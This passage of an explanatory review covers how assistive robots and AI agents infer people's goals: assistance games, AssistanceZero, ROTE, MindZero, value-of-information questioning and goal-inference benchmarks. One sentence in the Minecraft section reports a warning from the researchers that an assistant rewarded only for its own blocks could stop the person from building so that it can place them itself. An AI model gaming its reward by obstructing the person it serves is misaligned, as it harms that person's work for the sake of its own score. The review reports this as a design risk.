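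However, zero is a lenient threshold. Suppose the similarities to three goals are 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, so the person's direction is 73 degrees off even the closest goal. With equal starting weights and a β of 2, the first goal's probability would still pass 80% on the sixth update. The check also becomes weaker as the list grows. If the goals lay in random directions, all the similarities would be negative one time in eight with three goals, but only about one time in a thousand with ten. The low value of α limits the harm, but a stricter threshold or an explicit "none of these" option might detect a missing goal sooner.

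The robot also needs a way to help with goals newly added to the list. A language model writes a short program for each one, using basic functions such as moving the arm to a given position. If the robot has no program for a goal, it assumes the arm should move in a straight line toward the object. It records how the person completes the task, and the language model uses the recording to write or improve the program for next time.

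### The user study

Fu and colleagues compared their system with SAPS, CASPER and unaided joystick control. Twelve people carried out tabletop tasks in three scenes, each with several objects. Their system and CASPER received no description of the tasks, but SAPS users said their goal aloud, which gave SAPS an advantage. In the first two scenes, SAPS had extra training on the tasks, and the other two systems started with suitable skills. In the third scene, none of the three systems had any preparation.

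In the first two scenes, people succeeded more often and finished sooner with the new system than with SAPS or CASPER. The new system also predicted their goals more accurately than CASPER did. Success rates and completion times were similar to those with unaided control, but people spent less of the time operating the joystick. Eleven of the 12 people preferred the new system, and one preferred unaided control. Some complained that SAPS resisted their movements and that CASPER kept interrupting with wrong guesses.

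The robot had no skills for the task in the third scene, so people had to steer it through the whole task on the first attempt. By the third attempt, every participant succeeded with the new system, compared with about 67% for SAPS. But people repeated the tasks only with the new system, so practice may explain some of this improvement.

SAPS and CASPER both improved on unaided control in their own studies, so their poor results here may be partly due to the conditions. In the SAPS study, people watched the real arm through a webcam and usually failed without help, whereas here they sat next to the table and did well on their own. CASPER also ran on a different language model here than in its own study.

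The participants were students and others from a university campus, with an average age of 22, not people who need an assistive arm. For someone who finds a joystick tiring, less steering could matter more than a faster finish. The researchers also labelled the objects with printed markers, so the robot didn't have to recognise them. They did not separately measure how often the arm handed back control when the person's goal was missing, or how often it helped with the wrong goal instead.

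## Learning to assist across a very large goal space

The systems described so far do most of their work while someone is waiting for help. After each of the person's actions, they propose goals, simulate plans and update weights. A designer can instead do much of this work in advance by training a neural network on many simulated people. The trained network then uses a person's behaviour to produce a prediction or a helpful action in a single pass. Machine-learning researchers call this amortised inference. The pass takes about as long whether the person has three possible goals or a million, whereas exact inference takes longer with every added goal.

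ToMnet, the system that needed 32 million training examples, was an early version of this. In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained it to watch simulated agents in small mazes with four coloured objects. Each agent usually had one favourite object and planned the best route to it. ToMnet summarised what an agent had done in earlier mazes, then used the summary to predict its next move and the object it would take in a new one. The network had no built-in planner or likelihood formula. In a simpler test, with agents that moved at random but had fixed habits, its predictions closely matched those of exact Bayesian inference. They were worse for agents from a different population than the one used in training, because the training population had in effect supplied the prior.

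The figure of 32 million comes from two million rounds of training with 16 examples each. The examples Jara-Ettinger called labelled used the agents' own later moves as labels, so nobody had to say what any agent wanted. A simulator can produce such examples easily, but recording that many in real homes would be very difficult. His other objection, that these networks transfer poorly to new tasks and environments, matters more for a household robot. He suggested having a network make a first guess and a planner refine it, which is roughly what NOPA later did.

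### Assistance games

ToMnet only makes predictions. To train a network to help, a designer also has to define what counts as helping, which is the purpose of an assistance game. Laidlaw and colleagues define the game by the following parts:

- the possible states of the world, s
- the actions available to the person, a_H, and to the assistant, a_R
- the possible reward parameters, θ, each of which describes something the person might want
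- the probability of each combination of starting state and θ
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and both actions
- a reward R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), which the person and the assistant share
- a discount factor γ, which again makes later rewards count for less

The person chooses actions knowing θ. The assistant knows only the history of states and actions. Together they try to maximise the expected value of

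Σ γ^(t−1) · R(s_t, a_H,t, a_R,t; θ)

where t counts the time steps. The assistant therefore has to act well on average over everything the person might want, given what it has seen.

In the kitchen example, the probabilities after the first step were 0.44 for the cup, 0.44 for the kettle and 0.13 for the fridge. Suppose that fetching the right thing is worth 1, fetching the wrong thing is worth −1, and clearing the counter is worth 0.5 if the person wants the cup or the kettle and 0 if they want the fridge. Fetching the kettle is then worth about −0.13 on average and clearing the counter is worth 0.44, so the robot should clear the counter, even though it can't tell which of the two things on it the person wants. After the second step, the kettle's probability is 0.86, and fetching it is worth 0.72 on average.

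This calculation accounts for only the next step. A good assistant also has to consider what it will learn later and how its actions will affect what the person does. If the designer fixes a model of how the person behaves, the game becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a standard problem in which an agent has to act while part of the state, here θ, is hidden. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes this approach for an assistant that can also ask questions.

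POMDPs are very hard to solve exactly, and games in which both sides can adapt are even harder. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), whose running example has two goals, points out that the robot's beliefs depend on the person's whole policy, because the policy determines how likely each action is under each goal.

*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a simpler game that the two sides play many times. In each round, the person acts once and the assistant responds once. Even with 20 possible preferences and five actions for each side, there are about 3 × 10¹⁷ pairs of policies. The paper gives learning algorithms for both sides whose average reward approaches at least 63% (1 − 1/e) of what the best pair would earn. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, unless two classes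 of problem that most computer scientists think are different are the same. The running time grows as a fixed power of the number of preferences, which is promising for a thousand preferences but impractical for 10⁴⁰⁰.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues gave up such guarantees and trained a network for one large game. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game in which players place and break blocks. Only the person, not the assistant, can see the plan of the house. The grid measures 11 by 10 by 10 positions, and there are over 20,000 possible actions, though few are allowed at a time. Placing or breaking a block earns 1 point if it brings the building closer to the plan and loses 1 if it moves the building further from it.

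A planned house fits within a 9 by 8 by 8 grid of 576 positions. Each position can hold any of ten block types, counting air, so there are at most 10⁵⁷⁶ possible houses. Laidlaw and colleagues report 10⁴⁰⁰ goals, which equals the number of ways to fill 400 positions with any of the ten types.

They first tried PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that gradually makes well-rewarded actions more likely. PPO easily learned to build houses when it could see the plan. Without the plan, it learned to do almost nothing. A block has to be right more than half the time to be worth placing, and an untrained assistant's blocks are usually wrong. If only 10% of them are right, each block loses 0.8 points on average, while standing still loses nothing. The assistant could do better once it learned to predict the house, but it had to learn this from the same score, which was noisy because it included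 points from the person's actions and because even a sensible guess sometimes lost a point.

Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks, and adding a training signal for placing correct ones, helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that the first change could be dangerous, because an assistant could earn more by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

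Their solution, AssistanceZero, separates predicting from acting. It extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible moves. AlphaZero knows the rules for winning and can work out the position after each move. An assistant knows neither the reward nor what the person will do next, so AssistanceZero learns to predict both:

1. A neural network reads the history of the game. It predicts which block belongs at each position and what the person will do next. It also suggests actions for the assistant and estimates the future reward.
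2. The program simulates one of the suggested actions, together with a human action drawn from the network's predictions.
3. It estimates the reward by averaging over the houses the network considers possible.
4. It repeats this many times, looking further ahead along the more promising sequences, and then chooses an action.
5. Training adjusts the network's predictions toward the real house and the person's real actions, and its suggestions toward the actions that the search favoured.

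The last step gives the network much better information than PPO had. In training, the simulator has access to the real house, so it can correct the prediction for every position after every time step, even if the assistant stood still. The predictions helped when the program used them to plan, but predicting the house was not enough by itself. When Laidlaw and colleagues added this prediction as a side task for the best version of PPO, the assistant built 3% of the house instead of 7%.

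| Assistant | Blocks placed or broken by the simulated person | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | – |
| PPO | 203 | 0% |
| PPO with both changes, without memory | 191 | 7% |
| AssistanceZero | 158 | 27% |

The simulated person also completed more of the house with AssistanceZero (80%) than alone (71%). All the test houses were new to the assistant. After training, Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose actions directly. The results hardly changed, which suggests that the assistant had already done its compute-heavy planning during training.

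### Simulated people and real players

How well an assistant trained this way performs depends on its model of the person. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight such models, including two that tried only to maximise reward, one of which approximated the Boltzmann rule. Both completed about 80% of a house in three minutes, whereas real people completed 25%. Neither predicted people's actions well, and the assistants trained with them were among the worst.

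Models trained to imitate recordings of five people predicted actions much better but built too slowly. The best compromise was a simulated person that combined imitation with search. AssistanceZero cut that simulated person's actions from 245 to 179 and built 26% of the house. Eighteen recorded games were enough to make the imitation models useful, far fewer than ToMnet's 32 million examples, although AssistanceZero then needed much simulated practice.

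Sixteen people then tried the assistant. Each built the same house five times, first for practice and then, in varied order, alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained by imitation, and with an experienced human player. Neither the AI assistants nor the human helper could see the plan. Participants needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than on their own. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation-trained assistant and 4.0 for the human expert.

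Laidlaw and colleagues describe three examples of its behaviour. After a player outlined the foundation, it dug out the inside. It continued a roof that the player had started, leaving the player free to work elsewhere. It also built some walls one block too high, and when the player broke one of the extra blocks, it helped remove the rest. Nobody had programmed this response to corrections. Breaking a block the assistant has just placed is strong evidence about the plan, and the network had learned what similar evidence implied for the neighbouring blocks.

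The study is good evidence that an assistant trained with simulated people can help real ones. But the participants had a complete plan in front of them and wanted only to follow it. Someone cooking dinner may not have decided what to make and may change their mind when they see what is in the fridge.

### Why 10⁴⁰⁰ goals are fewer than they sound

Suppose all 10⁴⁰⁰ houses were equally probable, and each action were ten times as likely under the right house as under any other. By the earlier arithmetic, the assistant would need to see about 401 actions to be 91% sure of the right house. The better simulated builder finished most of a house alone in 245 actions, so an assistant that had to identify the exact house first would usually be too late to help.

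AssistanceZero can help earlier because nearly all of the 10⁴⁰⁰ arrangements are random heaps of blocks, while the plans came from a collection of houses with walls, floors and roofs that people had built for an earlier study. In these houses, a stone block in one corner makes stone more likely along the whole wall. Training on some of the houses gave the network a prior for the others, much as the dictionary did in Block Words. The test used new houses from the same collection, so it doesn't show whether AssistanceZero could help someone build something else, such as a bridge.

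The scoring also makes the problem easier, because the score adds up block by block. The program can calculate the expected reward of placing a block from the probabilities at that position alone, so the network gives 11,000 probabilities (ten for each of 1,100 positions) instead of one for each possible house. Suppose the network's prediction has a 99% chance of being right at each of 400 positions, and its errors are independent. The chance that it has the whole house right is only 2%, but if the program places 100 of those blocks, it should get 99 right and one wrong, for a score of 98.

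Some household tasks divide up this way. A robot setting the table for six is still useful if it gets five of the plates right. But a robot that makes coffee with salt instead of sugar ruins the drink, even though most of the ingredients are right. When the value of one part depends on the others, separate predictions for each part are not enough.

Most of the assistant's actions were also easy to undo. A wrong block lowered the score by one point and took another action to remove. The assistant could therefore act on a 60% guess, which would be reckless if the action were throwing away food.

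### Behaviour as a program

A robot may be able to predict what someone will do without knowing what they want. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person stepping onto a pedestrian crossing. A driver can expect them to keep walking without knowing where they are going. Much of what people do at home is similarly routine and could be written as a short program, such as "if the kettle is empty, fill it, switch it on and get a cup."

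The researchers' system, ROTE, uses a language model to write many short Python programs that might have produced the observed behaviour, then weights them with Bayes' rule. Each program gives its predicted action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε among the others, which allows for occasional slips. With six possible actions and an ε of 0.1, the predicted action has a probability of 0.9 and each of the others 0.02. If one program predicts the observed action and another does not, that observation multiplies the odds of the first program relative to the second by 45. ROTE can replace unlikely programs with new ones, as a particle filter does, and combines the predictions of the best ones.

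A ROTE program gives the next action directly, without a planner. The programs that Davidson and colleagues used to represent goals only score what someone has done, so a planner still has to work out how to get a high score.

Jha and colleagues tested ROTE in a grid where agents moved around and carried coloured blocks. It predicted actions more accurately than a network trained by imitation, a language model answering directly, or AutoToM, and about as accurately as people did. In a household simulator, it was better than the other methods at predicting which of 19 high-level actions a language-model agent would take next.

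After watching an agent for 20 steps in one grid, ROTE could also predict its behaviour in another without writing new programs. It was less accurate there than in the original grid, but more accurate than the other methods. Writing the programs makes the first prediction slow, but running them again takes very little time, so ROTE can then predict many steps ahead quickly.

However, the tests suited programs rather well, because the human participants were acting out ten short scripts with simple rules to find, such as patrolling the grid or moving in an L-shape. ROTE did better than human observers on some repetitive scripts, but the observers did much better when someone was moving all the pink blocks to a corner. A goal is most useful for predicting this sort of behaviour, because the next action depends on where the remaining blocks are.

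*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) offers another way to avoid inferring goals. Its assistant tries to increase how much the person's actions influence what happens next. A kitchen robot with this objective might move a chair out of the way, which is useful for nearly every goal, but it would have no particular reason to bring the kettle.

### What a stated goal adds

Predicting a person's actions well does not necessarily make an assistant helpful. Laidlaw and colleagues trained one assistant on 10,000 simulated games to predict the builder's next action without seeing the plan, and to take that action itself when confident. It built only 2% of the house. Further training on nine recordings of the human expert raised this to 3%, compared with 26% for AssistanceZero with the same simulated person. More recordings might have helped. But the actions such an assistant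 predicts most confidently are often the ones the person is about to take anyway, while a helper usually needs to do something else, such as starting on another wall.

Knowing a person's goal also helps when the situation changes. If the kettle breaks, a program that ends with switching it on cannot predict what happens next. A robot that knows the person wants tea can plan again and put a pan of water on the stove. *Knowing me, knowing you* (Cuzzolin, Morelli and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of children walking to school who see an ice-cream van and run across the road. Their earlier movements would not predict this, but a car that took into account what children want could slow down in advance.

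Cuzzolin and colleagues add that theory-of-mind models can explain behaviour as well as predict it. If an assistant says "I thought you were making tea", the person can correct it in a few words. People can read ROTE's programs, but the programs describe what someone does and may leave out why. ToMnet summarises each agent as a list of numbers. In the simplest mazes, a plot of these numbers grouped agents by favourite object, but in a harder test the researchers could not find a clear pattern until they forced the network to compress its summaries.

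AssistanceZero's goal is easier to inspect than one might expect from a trained network, because it takes the form of a predicted house. A designer could show this prediction to the player, who could point out a wrong wall before the assistant built it. In the study, players could correct the assistant only through what they built or broke.

Amortised inference therefore doesn't have to give up stated goals. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, trained small language models to list several possible goals with a probability for each. Training rewards a list by

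Σ qᵢ · log(P(actions | goalᵢ) · P(goalᵢ)) − Σ qᵢ · log qᵢ

where qᵢ is the probability the model gives to goal i. A planner or another language model supplies the likelihoods, so nobody has to label what the person wanted. For a fixed list, the reward is highest when the probabilities follow Bayes' rule. If prior times likelihood is 0.08 for tea and 0.02 for coffee, the best answer is 80% tea and 20% coffee. The second sum rewards spreading the probability, which stops the model from settling on one goal too early.

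Twelve people used the trained model in simulated household tasks like those in the NOPA study, and it sped up their work by 19.7%, compared with 2.6% for the same model without this training. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger general model, sped up their work by 23.4%, but the difference from the trained model was not significant. In simulation, keeping only one goal instead of several cut the speed-up from 19.1% to 10.3%.

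MindZero's goals still came from a few predefined types, such as setting the table. During training, a language model rated how plausible each proposed goal was for a household, and gave a very low prior to putting an apple in the dishwasher. Without a check like this, MindZero could get a high likelihood by proposing a goal that included every object in the room. The check would also make MindZero less likely to infer a strange goal that someone really had.

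## When to ask the person

A robot that can't tell what someone wants from their behaviour can ask. An ideal yes-or-no question halves the remaining candidates, so ten questions can separate 1,000 goals and twenty can separate a million. But most people don't want to answer ten questions about a task as small as making tea, so the robot has to decide which questions, if any, are worth asking.

One approach is to ask the question that should reduce uncertainty most. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) do this with a cooking robot in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. In their example, someone asks for a quick Italian dinner and puts pasta in a pot, and the robot asks whether they want red or white sauce. It picks the question with the highest information gain, meaning how much the answer should reduce the entropy of its beliefs. It asks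 only when that entropy is high compared with a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after a question and then falls, so the robot doesn't ask several in a row.

This rule doesn't account for whether the answer would change what the robot does next. Suppose someone is equally likely to want tea or coffee, and the robot is about to fill the kettle. Asking would remove all the uncertainty, but the water has to boil either way. The answer matters only when the robot has to reach for the tea or the coffee.

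### What an answer is worth

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, write it for a question q as

VoI(q) = Σ P(answer) · V(beliefs after that answer) − V(beliefs now)

V is the expected value of the robot's best action given those beliefs. The robot should ask if the value of information is greater than the penalty for asking.

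Suppose the robot scores 1 for bringing the right drink and 0 for the wrong one, and loses 0.1 for asking a question. If it asks, it always brings the right drink, so asking is worth 0.9.

| The robot's beliefs | Value of acting now | Value of asking first |
|---|---|---|
| 60% tea, 40% coffee | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 95% tea, 5% coffee | 0.95 | 0.9 |

The robot should ask at 60/40 and act at 95/5. With these payoffs, it should ask whenever it is less than 90% sure, but that threshold changes with the stakes. If the wrong drink would cause an allergic reaction and has a payoff of −10, acting at 95/5 has an expected value of only 0.45, so the robot should ask.

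Many systems use a fixed threshold anyway. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026), a language model gives one number for its confidence in its next action and another for how incomplete the request is. The program asks the person only when the request seems too incomplete. Separating the two is useful because asking what someone wants won't help a robot that already knows but can't find the cup. But the threshold is the same whether a mistake would waste a teabag or make someone ill.

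Dong and colleagues tested their rule on two guessing games. Identifying one of 100 animals was worth 1 point, and diagnosing one of 15 diseases was worth 10. With the same penalty per question in both games, their system kept asking about the disease for several rounds after a confidence threshold would have stopped it. Across all their tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. But when the penalty was 0.2 points per question, it scored −0.96 with one language model, when it would have scored 0 by never asking. With accurate estimates, the rule should do at least as well on average as acting immediately, so the language model probably overestimated the value of some answers.

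### Asking, acting or waiting for a correction

People also correct mistakes without being asked. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* presents REVOIR, an assistant that takes this into account. After each message from the person, it does the following:

1. A language model writes several sentences describing what the person might want. It can keep or drop earlier ones.
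2. It scores how well each fits the conversation, and the program turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
3. It suggests some questions. For each question and each possible intent, it simulates the person's answer, updates the weights and estimates how well it could then help.
4. It estimates the value of acting now. If the person can correct it, this includes the value of trying again after a simulated correction.
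5. It asks its best question if that is worth more than acting, after subtracting the effort of reading and writing the messages.

This is a particle filter much like the one for Block Words, with sentences instead of words. The weights are rough. In the question-answering version, scores run from 0 to 10, so an intent that fits perfectly gets a weight of only 33% if four others score 5.

Letting the person correct the robot can reverse the decision about the drinks. Suppose the odds are 60/40 in favor of tea, the robot starts making tea, and the person can still say "coffee, please", which lowers the value of the outcome by 0.1. Acting is worth 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, which is better than asking. If the correction would come after the robot has poured the tea and would lower the value by 0.5, acting is worth 0.8 and the robot should ask first.

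REVOIR can also maximise information gain if its designer replaces the value of helping with a reward for certainty. The researchers compared the two versions on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several remakes. A simulated user had one meaning in mind. The results below, scored from 0 to 1, are for a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a generous limit on message length.

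| What the assistant maximises | Can the user correct it? | Questions | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of information | No | 5.2 | – | 0.55 |
| Value of information | Yes | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.57 |
| Information gain | No | 8.2 | – | 0.53 |
| Information gain | Yes | 7.8 | 1.5 | 0.56 |

The scores hardly differed, so the main benefit was less work for the user. When corrections were possible, REVOIR asked less than half as many questions as before, while the other version asked nearly as many.

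REVOIR did better in simulated household tasks. The assistant had to make breakfast for someone with hidden preferences, such as using non-dairy milk or serving drinks first. The table shows the share of preferences the assistant satisfied, with ranges covering two groups of simulated people.

| Assistant | Preferences satisfied | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 28–29% | 0 |
| Fine-tuned to ask | 43–44% | 10 |
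| Always asks | 51–52% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 50–52% | 2 |
| REVOIR with examples of other people's preferences | 56–59% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences from the start | 66% | 0 |

The 59% is for people whose preferences were among the examples, and the 56% is for new people. Much of REVOIR's success came from how it represented preferences. A version that compared six complete sets of preferences satisfied only 33–36% without examples, no better than ordinary prompting. The version in the table gave each of 16 possible preferences its own probability, which covers 65,536 combinations. AssistanceZero predicted each block of a house separately for the same reason.

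### Choosing the right question

Language models don't seem to make this comparison on their own. The REVOIR researchers also tested ordinary agents that reason before they answer or ask. Above a low level of reasoning effort, GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions, and its answers did not consistently improve. It seems to have spent the extra effort trying to write a better answer rather than checking whether it had understood the question. Other models showed a similar trend.

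Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite avoided the problem by listing the actors from several versions of the film. These answers outscored every method that asked questions, partly because the scoring did not penalise length. A robot could similarly bring both tea and coffee, which makes sense if the extra drink is less trouble than a question.

Larger models also have trouble choosing questions. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave language models planning tasks in which a simulated colleague knew facts missing from the records. In one task, about scheduling rides, vehicle 1 had to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40. Only the fact about vehicle 1 changes the best plan, though the two sound equally important. Before submitting a plan, the three models that regularly asked questions learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of similar facts that did not.

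The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, planned very well when it had all the facts, but it submitted an unworkable first plan in 58% of the tasks. The colleague in the test answered only questions about specific things, so asking "any other constraints?" got no useful reply. A real colleague might well answer that question, so the test was probably harder than real life in this respect.

Tang et al. also recorded 19 people playing the colleague. When a plan was wrong, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct it, compared with 7% for a standard simulated user. These omissions matter more when there are more possible goals. If the only candidates are tea and coffee, "no, not that" identifies the right one, but with 1,000 goals it leaves 999. An assistant that expects detailed corrections will therefore act too soon.

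### Where the calculation falls short

REVOIR and the system by Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, which can badly underestimate the value of questions in a large goal space. Suppose 1,000 goals are equally probable, a correct guess scores 1, and each question subtracts 0.01. One ideal question raises the chance of guessing correctly from 0.1% to 0.2%. That adds only 0.001 to the expected score, less than the question subtracts, so the robot would guess immediately. Yet ten questions would identify the goal and subtract only 0.1 in total. REVOIR partly avoids this problem by considering only a few intents at a time and giving partial credit for imperfect help.

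Some facts are also worth knowing only in combination with others. In the ride-scheduling task, knowing about a 25-minute limit on each ride made no difference by itself. But a planner who knew the other facts and was unsure about the limit could end up with a plan 14% worse than necessary.

The robot also can't account for the value of learning about a goal that isn't on its list. Suppose it assigns 95% to tea and 5% to coffee, but there is really a 10% chance that the person wants something else, such as help with a leak. Acting on tea is then worth about 0.86. Asking "tea or coffee?" is worth 0.8, because the answer "neither" doesn't tell the robot what to do. Asking "what would you like?" is worth 0.9 if the robot can help with whatever the person says. With an explicit "none of these" candidate, the robot could calculate that the open question is the best choice. Dong and colleagues'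 system considers only questions with a fixed set of answers, which keeps the calculation manageable but excludes open questions.

Simulated users make asking look easier than it is. REVOIR still did well when the simulated user brushed off 20% of its questions, and people agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases about whether an answer was satisfactory. But the simulated user always had a definite meaning in mind. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants with 283 people. Training an assistant with a language model that played the user brought no clear benefit, as people preferred the result to the untrained assistant only 51% of the time. The figure was 58% when the simulated user had learned from real users' messages. REVOIR doesn't train on simulated conversations, but it relies on a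 language model to predict people's answers, so it could have similar problems.

Real people may find a question hard to answer, or not know what they want. *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026) addresses the first problem by having a robot consider how easy a question is to answer as well as how much the answer would reveal. For example, the robot can ask about a single visible feature of an object.

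Asking won't help if the person hasn't decided what to cook, because they have no settled answer to give. The person who eats biscuits every night and regrets it every morning could give a clear answer at either time, but the two would conflict. The value of information depends on how much each outcome is worth to the person, so the robot can't use it to decide which answer to follow.

### Acting so as to be understood

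People can also show their goals through their actions. Someone who knows that the robot is watching might pick up the coffee jar before filling the kettle, so that the robot can get the milk. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* analyses when this works, using a task in which a person and a robot build a shape from blocks.

Two blocks are already in a stack, and the person and the robot will each add one. One possible shape needs both new blocks at the side, and the other, an L, needs one at the side and one on top. The person goes first and wants both at the side, so they put a block there. Someone who wanted the L could have started with either move, so under ordinary inverse planning this move is twice as likely for the true goal as for the L. If the robot's prior for the true goal was below one third, its posterior is still below one half, and it builds the wrong shape by putting its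 own block on top. The person could not have prevented this by starting on top, and the result is the same if the robot assumes a more rational person.

The robot can fix this by assuming that the person anticipates how an ordinary robot would interpret each move. Someone who wanted the L would then start on top, because that leaves no doubt and takes no extra effort. A block at the side must therefore mean that both blocks belong there, whatever the robot's prior.

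The researchers prove that this reasoning gives the best possible result if every goal has its own distinguishing move and nobody loses anything by making it. The amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of goals. But no two goals can share a distinguishing move, so 1,000 goals would need at least 1,000 different moves. A sequence of ten two-way choices could in principle separate 1,000 goals, as ten yes-or-no questions can, but the researchers leave longer sequences and shared moves to future work.

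The method can also backfire if people aren't trying to be understood. Suppose 90% of people want the L, and half of those people start at the side without thinking about the robot. The ordinary robot always builds the L and is right 90% of the time. The new one misreads every L-builder who starts at the side, so it is right only 55% of the time. In this example, the new robot would do as well as the ordinary one only if at least 78% of people chose their moves with the robot in mind. The researchers reply that their robot at least gives people a way to get either shape, whereas the ordinary one never builds the rarer one.

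A robot can also act so that people reveal more about their goals. The robot in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) looks for situations where people with different goals would act differently. In a kitchen, it might put the tea and the coffee at opposite ends of the counter and watch which way the person walks. The robot then doesn't have to ask, but this is only worthwhile if the person minds the extra steps less than being asked.

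## Testing goal inference over large goal spaces

Most theory-of-mind tests list the possible goals in multiple-choice questions, so a system can do well on them without coming up with a goal itself. MMToM-QA, the test by Jin and colleagues, has 600 questions about 134 simulated videos of people looking for everyday objects, and each question has two options. In one video, Emily walks past a wine glass without picking it up, looks in a kitchen cabinet and heads for another. The question is whether she wants a cupcake or a wine glass. She might also want the bag of chips in one of the cabinets, but that isn't an option. Some questions also state what the person believes, which removes another unknown.

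*MuMA-ToM* (2024), a test about pairs of people, is designed to avoid a large space of hypotheses. Each question has three options, one of them clearly the most likely, and includes assumptions about the other mental states. For example, a question about what Mary believes includes the assumption that she is trying to hinder John.

PIP-ToM, the system by Liao and colleagues, takes the candidate answers as input and gets 95% of the MMToM-QA questions right with GPT-4o. To see what 95% could mean with a longer list, suppose a system gives every goal a score with some random error and picks the highest. If the errors follow a bell curve and all the wrong goals are equally tempting, its accuracy falls as follows:

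| Options | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 4 | 88% |
| 20 | 67% |
| 1,000 | 19% |

Real goals are not equally tempting, so this is only a rough guide.

### The same questions without options

*Benchmarking Egocentric Multimodal Goal Inference for Assistive Wearable Agents* (Veerabadran, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested the same goals in both formats. In the study, 348 people acted out short scripts while wearing camera glasses. In one script, the person puts something in a recycling bin and then looks at another item. The system has to infer what the person would want a digital assistant to do, such as look up whether the item can be recycled. In the free-answer version, a separate language model scored each answer 1, 0.5 or 0 for relevance.

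| Model | Correct with four options | Average score for free answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 88% | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 88% | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 72% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 43% | 0.32 |

The small Qwen model was much better than Llama at choosing an answer but worse at producing one. A designer who used the multiple-choice results to choose a model to generate proposals would have picked the wrong one.

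No fixed adjustment converts multiple-choice scores into open-ended scores. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 900 questions about what people believe, including what they believe about each other's beliefs, both with and without seven answer options. Adding the options raised Claude Opus 5.5's score from 34% to 92%, hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's (55% to 58%), and lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 36% to 30%.

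Rahimi, Grislain and colleagues (2026), in *IntentVLM*, built a system to give open-ended answers. One model takes a video and proposes up to five intentions, and another picks one of them. The main reported accuracy is about 80%, and 85% on the test set, where people scored 78%. But these figures measure how often the second model chooses correctly among five answers supplied by the test. An earlier GPT model got 52% on the same test without the videos, when guessing would give 20%, so the questions and options reveal a lot about the correct answers.

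When the system had to produce its own answers, it scored about 20 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct ones. Word overlap is a crude measure, since "make coffee" shares half its words with "make tea" and none with "brew an espresso". The two-step system did better than a model trained to answer directly, which scored about 13, but no better than that model without the training. One reason may be that the proposal model learned from the test's own answer options, four-fifths of which are wrong. Rahimi and colleagues don't report how often the true intention was among the five proposals, so it is hard to tell which of the two models needs improving.

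### A test procedure

For each person, a better test would record whether the true goal was among the candidates, where the system ranked it, how confident the system was, and how many actions it had observed.

If the system proposes the true goal in 60% of cases and ranks it first in 90% of those, its accuracy is 54%. Perfect ranking would raise this only to 60%, and further gains would require better proposals.

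Standard tests of goal recognition can't show this, because the true goal is always among the candidates. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (2019) counts an answer as correct if the true goal is among those the system rates most likely. *Temporally Extended Goal Recognition in Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Domain Models* (2023) uses a stricter measure, how often the true goal ranks first. Rabkina, Kantharaju and colleagues (2022) made the task harder in *Evaluation of Goal Recognition Systems on Unreliable Data and Uninspectable Agents* by leaving out some actions and misreporting others, as a robot might if it mistook a cup for a jar. All three systems they tested did worse, but the true goal was still one of a known set.

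The tester should repeat the measurements as the number of goals grows from 3 to 1,000. The results might look like this made-up example:

| Goals in the test | True goal proposed | Ranked first when proposed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| 100 | 80% | 92% | 74% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 90% | 54% |

Most of the loss here comes from the proposals. With 1,000 goals, perfect proposals and the same ranking would give an accuracy of 90%.

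If a system works from a list, the tester can reuse the same recordings and add wrong goals to the list, some of which should resemble the true goal. In the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, the best model in a comparison with people got 91% right when the wrong options were unlike the true goal and 84% when they were similar. If a system proposes its own goals, a longer list has no effect, so the tester has to record people pursuing a wider range of goals. About 400 recordings are enough to estimate overall accuracy to within five percentage points, but if there are 1,000 possible goals, most won't appear in the recordings, and the tester couldn't tell which ones the system handles badly.

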